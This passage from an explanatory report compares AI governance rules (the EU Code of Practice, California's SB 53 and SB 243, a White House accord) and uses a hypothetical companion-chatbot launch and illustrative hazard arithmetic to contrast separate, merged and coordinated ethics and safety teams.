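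The EU code comes closest to Schuett's three lines. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can also show in other ways that they comply with the law behind the code. The European Commission's enforcement powers, such as demanding information or recalling a model, apply from August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, based the template in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the code. The template covers the allocation of responsibilities and resources, and a "healthy risk culture".

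The code applies only to the most capable general-purpose models, not to the products built on them, according to its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). A company should consider how people are likely to use its model, and the chapter's examples of possible risks include discrimination and harm to public mental health and privacy. A diligent company might therefore assess emotional reliance, but the code doesn't require this in every case. It does always require companies to assess risks from weapons and manipulation.

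SB 53 leaves the structure to the company, which must describe its governance practices and follow them. The law's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude most harm from a companion chatbot. For example, if 60 lonely users killed themselves in 60 different towns, their deaths would probably not count as a single incident. The law's special protection for whistleblowers covers only employees whose job involves the most serious safety incidents, so an ethicist worried about lonely users would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, but doesn't specify which team should run it.

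The White House accord prescribes the most structure. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page, deliberately light-touch document that President Trump called "morally binding". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers:

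1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of directors that receives reports from all of them.

This is close to the three lines, with an outside auditor added. However, Schuett's model requires an internal auditor to be independent of management, and the wording of the second layer doesn't require this of the internal team.

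On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum standards for their controls, and they will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

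The auditors will also have the narrow task of assessing whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". If a company has no control for emotional reliance, its auditor could find everything operating as intended while thousands of users came to depend on the chatbot. None of the three sets of rules requires a company to employ an ethicist or to say how its ethics and safety teams should work together.

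### Launching a companion chatbot

A hypothetical company is about to release a companion chatbot for adults. The chatbot remembers what users tell it and sometimes messages them first.

The safety staff want to keep protecting users who have talked about suicide, so they have the chatbot save a warning in its memory of the conversation. For the next few weeks, the warning makes the chatbot more careful if the user asks about, say, painkillers. The ethics staff worry about privacy and insist on a "Delete everything" button that actually deletes everything. Both ideas are sensible, but a user who presses the button to erase that conversation also erases the warning.

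**Separate structure.** The safety team finds that the warning works in conversations where nobody presses the button. The ethics team tests the button and confirms that it erases everything, and both teams approve the launch. The next evening, the woman asks about painkillers, and the chatbot answers her as it would any other user. The FDA and the RAC made a similar mistake in Jesse Gelsinger's trial.

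Nobody has considered whether users will become dependent on the chatbot, either. The safety team covers self-harm and severe risks, the ethics team covers privacy and fairness, and each thinks dependence is the other's job. Still, separation helps if the product manager wants to drop the button to save money, because the ethics team has its own boss and its own power to refuse.

In a **merged structure**, the same people test the warning and the button, and one of them notices within an afternoon that the two conflict. The head of the team decides to keep the warning for 30 days after deletion. This is probably a good decision, but the button is still labeled "Delete everything" because changing it would mean rewriting the privacy notice before Friday's launch. Nobody outside the team hears about the compromise, because the directors receive only a single report that the product has passed.

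The team now covers dependence, but most of its members used to work in security, so they spend two days on it and three weeks on hacking.

**Coordinated structure.** The developers submit one form to both teams. It lists every hazard and the person responsible for it, and the launch can't go ahead if any name is missing. No one is listed for dependence, so the teams have to decide who will be responsible for it. The safety team then estimates what the button will do. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, about 1,500 of a million users would show signs of suicidal planning each week. If a tenth of them delete the conversation, 150 people a week would lose the extra protection.

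The ethics team agrees that the warning should be kept but objects to the button's misleading label. The two sets of reviewers send the developers a single list of questions, as in the UK's combined review. A named executive reads both assessments, decides to keep the warning for 30 days and has this stated on the button, and the product launches two weeks late.

How well this arrangement works depends on the executive. One who cares mostly about the launch date could overrule both assessments. The company could let either team appeal to the board's committee, though it would then need directors who could respond within days.

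The earlier designs would affect this launch at different stages. A statement like Stanford's would have made the developers consider dependence before building anything. An ethics board could replace the executive or hear the appeal. An internal auditor might check six months later, find that the warnings actually last for a year, and tell the directors.

### How many hazards would each structure miss?

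Simple arithmetic can show which features of these structures matter most. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them at an AI company. Suppose the product has 100 hazards, and a reviewer responsible for a hazard misses it 20% of the time.

With separate remits, 15 of the 100 hazards belong to neither team, so both teams miss them. The teams also miss 20% of the other 85, which is 17, for a total of 32. A merged team is responsible for all 100, but suppose it misses 25% of them because its members cover more subjects.

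Two teams that both check everything do much better, because a hazard gets through only if both miss it. If their mistakes are independent, the second team misses 20% of the 20 hazards the first team misses, so 4 get through. But reviewers at the same company may read the same test results and share the same assumptions. If the second team repeats 60% of the first team's misses, 12 get through.

| Arrangement | Hazards missed out of 100 |
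|---|---|
| Separate remits, 15 hazards unowned | 32 |
| One merged team | 25 |
| Separate remits, every hazard owned by one team | 20 |
| Both teams check everything, second repeats 60% of the first's misses | 12 |
| Both teams check everything, independent mistakes | 4 |

The third row may be the most useful for a company with little money. Giving every hazard an owner cuts the number missed from 32 to 20 without checking any hazard twice. The separate teams would also miss fewer hazards than the merged team, which misses 25, if they left fewer than about 6 unowned. With 6 unowned, they would miss those 6 plus 20% of the other 94, which is just under 25.

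Checking everything twice takes far more work. If the company hires no one and both teams have to rush, each might miss 40% of hazards instead of 20%. If the second team still misses 60% of the hazards the first team missed, 24 get through, which is hardly better than the merged team's result. This count also treats all hazards as equal, although missing one that kills people is much worse than missing ten minor ones.

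Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. Suppose the chatbot has 100 harmless features, such as remembering a user's birthday, and each of two teams wrongly objects to 10 of them. If the teams' mistakes are independent, 81 features (90% of 90%) pass both reviews, and at least one team objects to the other 19. Fewer features would draw objections if the teams tended to object to the same ones.

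The company could reduce false alarms by blocking a feature only when both teams object. If the teams' mistakes were independent, it would wrongly block only 1 harmless feature in 100. But it would release a hazard whenever either team missed it. Each team misses 20 hazards. If the second team repeats 60% of the first's misses, they miss 12 of the same hazards, so the company would release 28 in total, more than the merged team misses.
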